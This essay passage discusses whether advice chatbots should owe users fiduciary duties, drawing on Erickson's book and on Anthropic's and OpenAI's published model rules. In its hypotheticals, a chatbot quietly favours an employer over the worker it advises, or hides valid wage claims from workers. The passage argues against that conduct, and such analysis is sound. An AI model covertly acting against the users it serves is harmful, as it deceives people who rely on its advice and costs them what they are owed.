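Besides not deceiving their clients, lawyers and doctors have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interests and to avoid or disclose conflicts. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that chatbots designed to seem like trusted advisers should meet the same standard, although the law doesn't currently require it. For example, a chatbot whose platform takes money from payday lenders would have to disclose this to a user who asks about business loans. Erickson responds to the objection that a chatbot is only a tool by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

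Such a duty would prohibit a personnel chatbot from quietly protecting the employer at the expense of the worker asking for advice. It wouldn't require the chatbot to side with the user, because an adviser who encourages a hopeless claim isn't serving the client. Erickson therefore wants chatbots to admit uncertainty and to challenge users gently. But a general-purpose chatbot may advise both a landlord and the landlord's tenant, which a law firm would usually have to avoid. It can be loyal to both only where their interests don't conflict, such as in getting an accurate account of the law.

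Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that bear on this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets businesses restrict what Claude does for their users but not turn it against those users' basic interests. It also says that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, told them not to flatter users or pursue their own agenda. OpenAI has since reorganized the document around broader values, including honesty.

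An auditor can use these documents to judge an operator's instructions. For example, telling a chatbot to hide valid wage claims from workers would clearly conflict with Anthropic's rules. The documents are less useful for judging a bias that nobody asked for, because they set no limit on how much error rates can differ between workers and employers.
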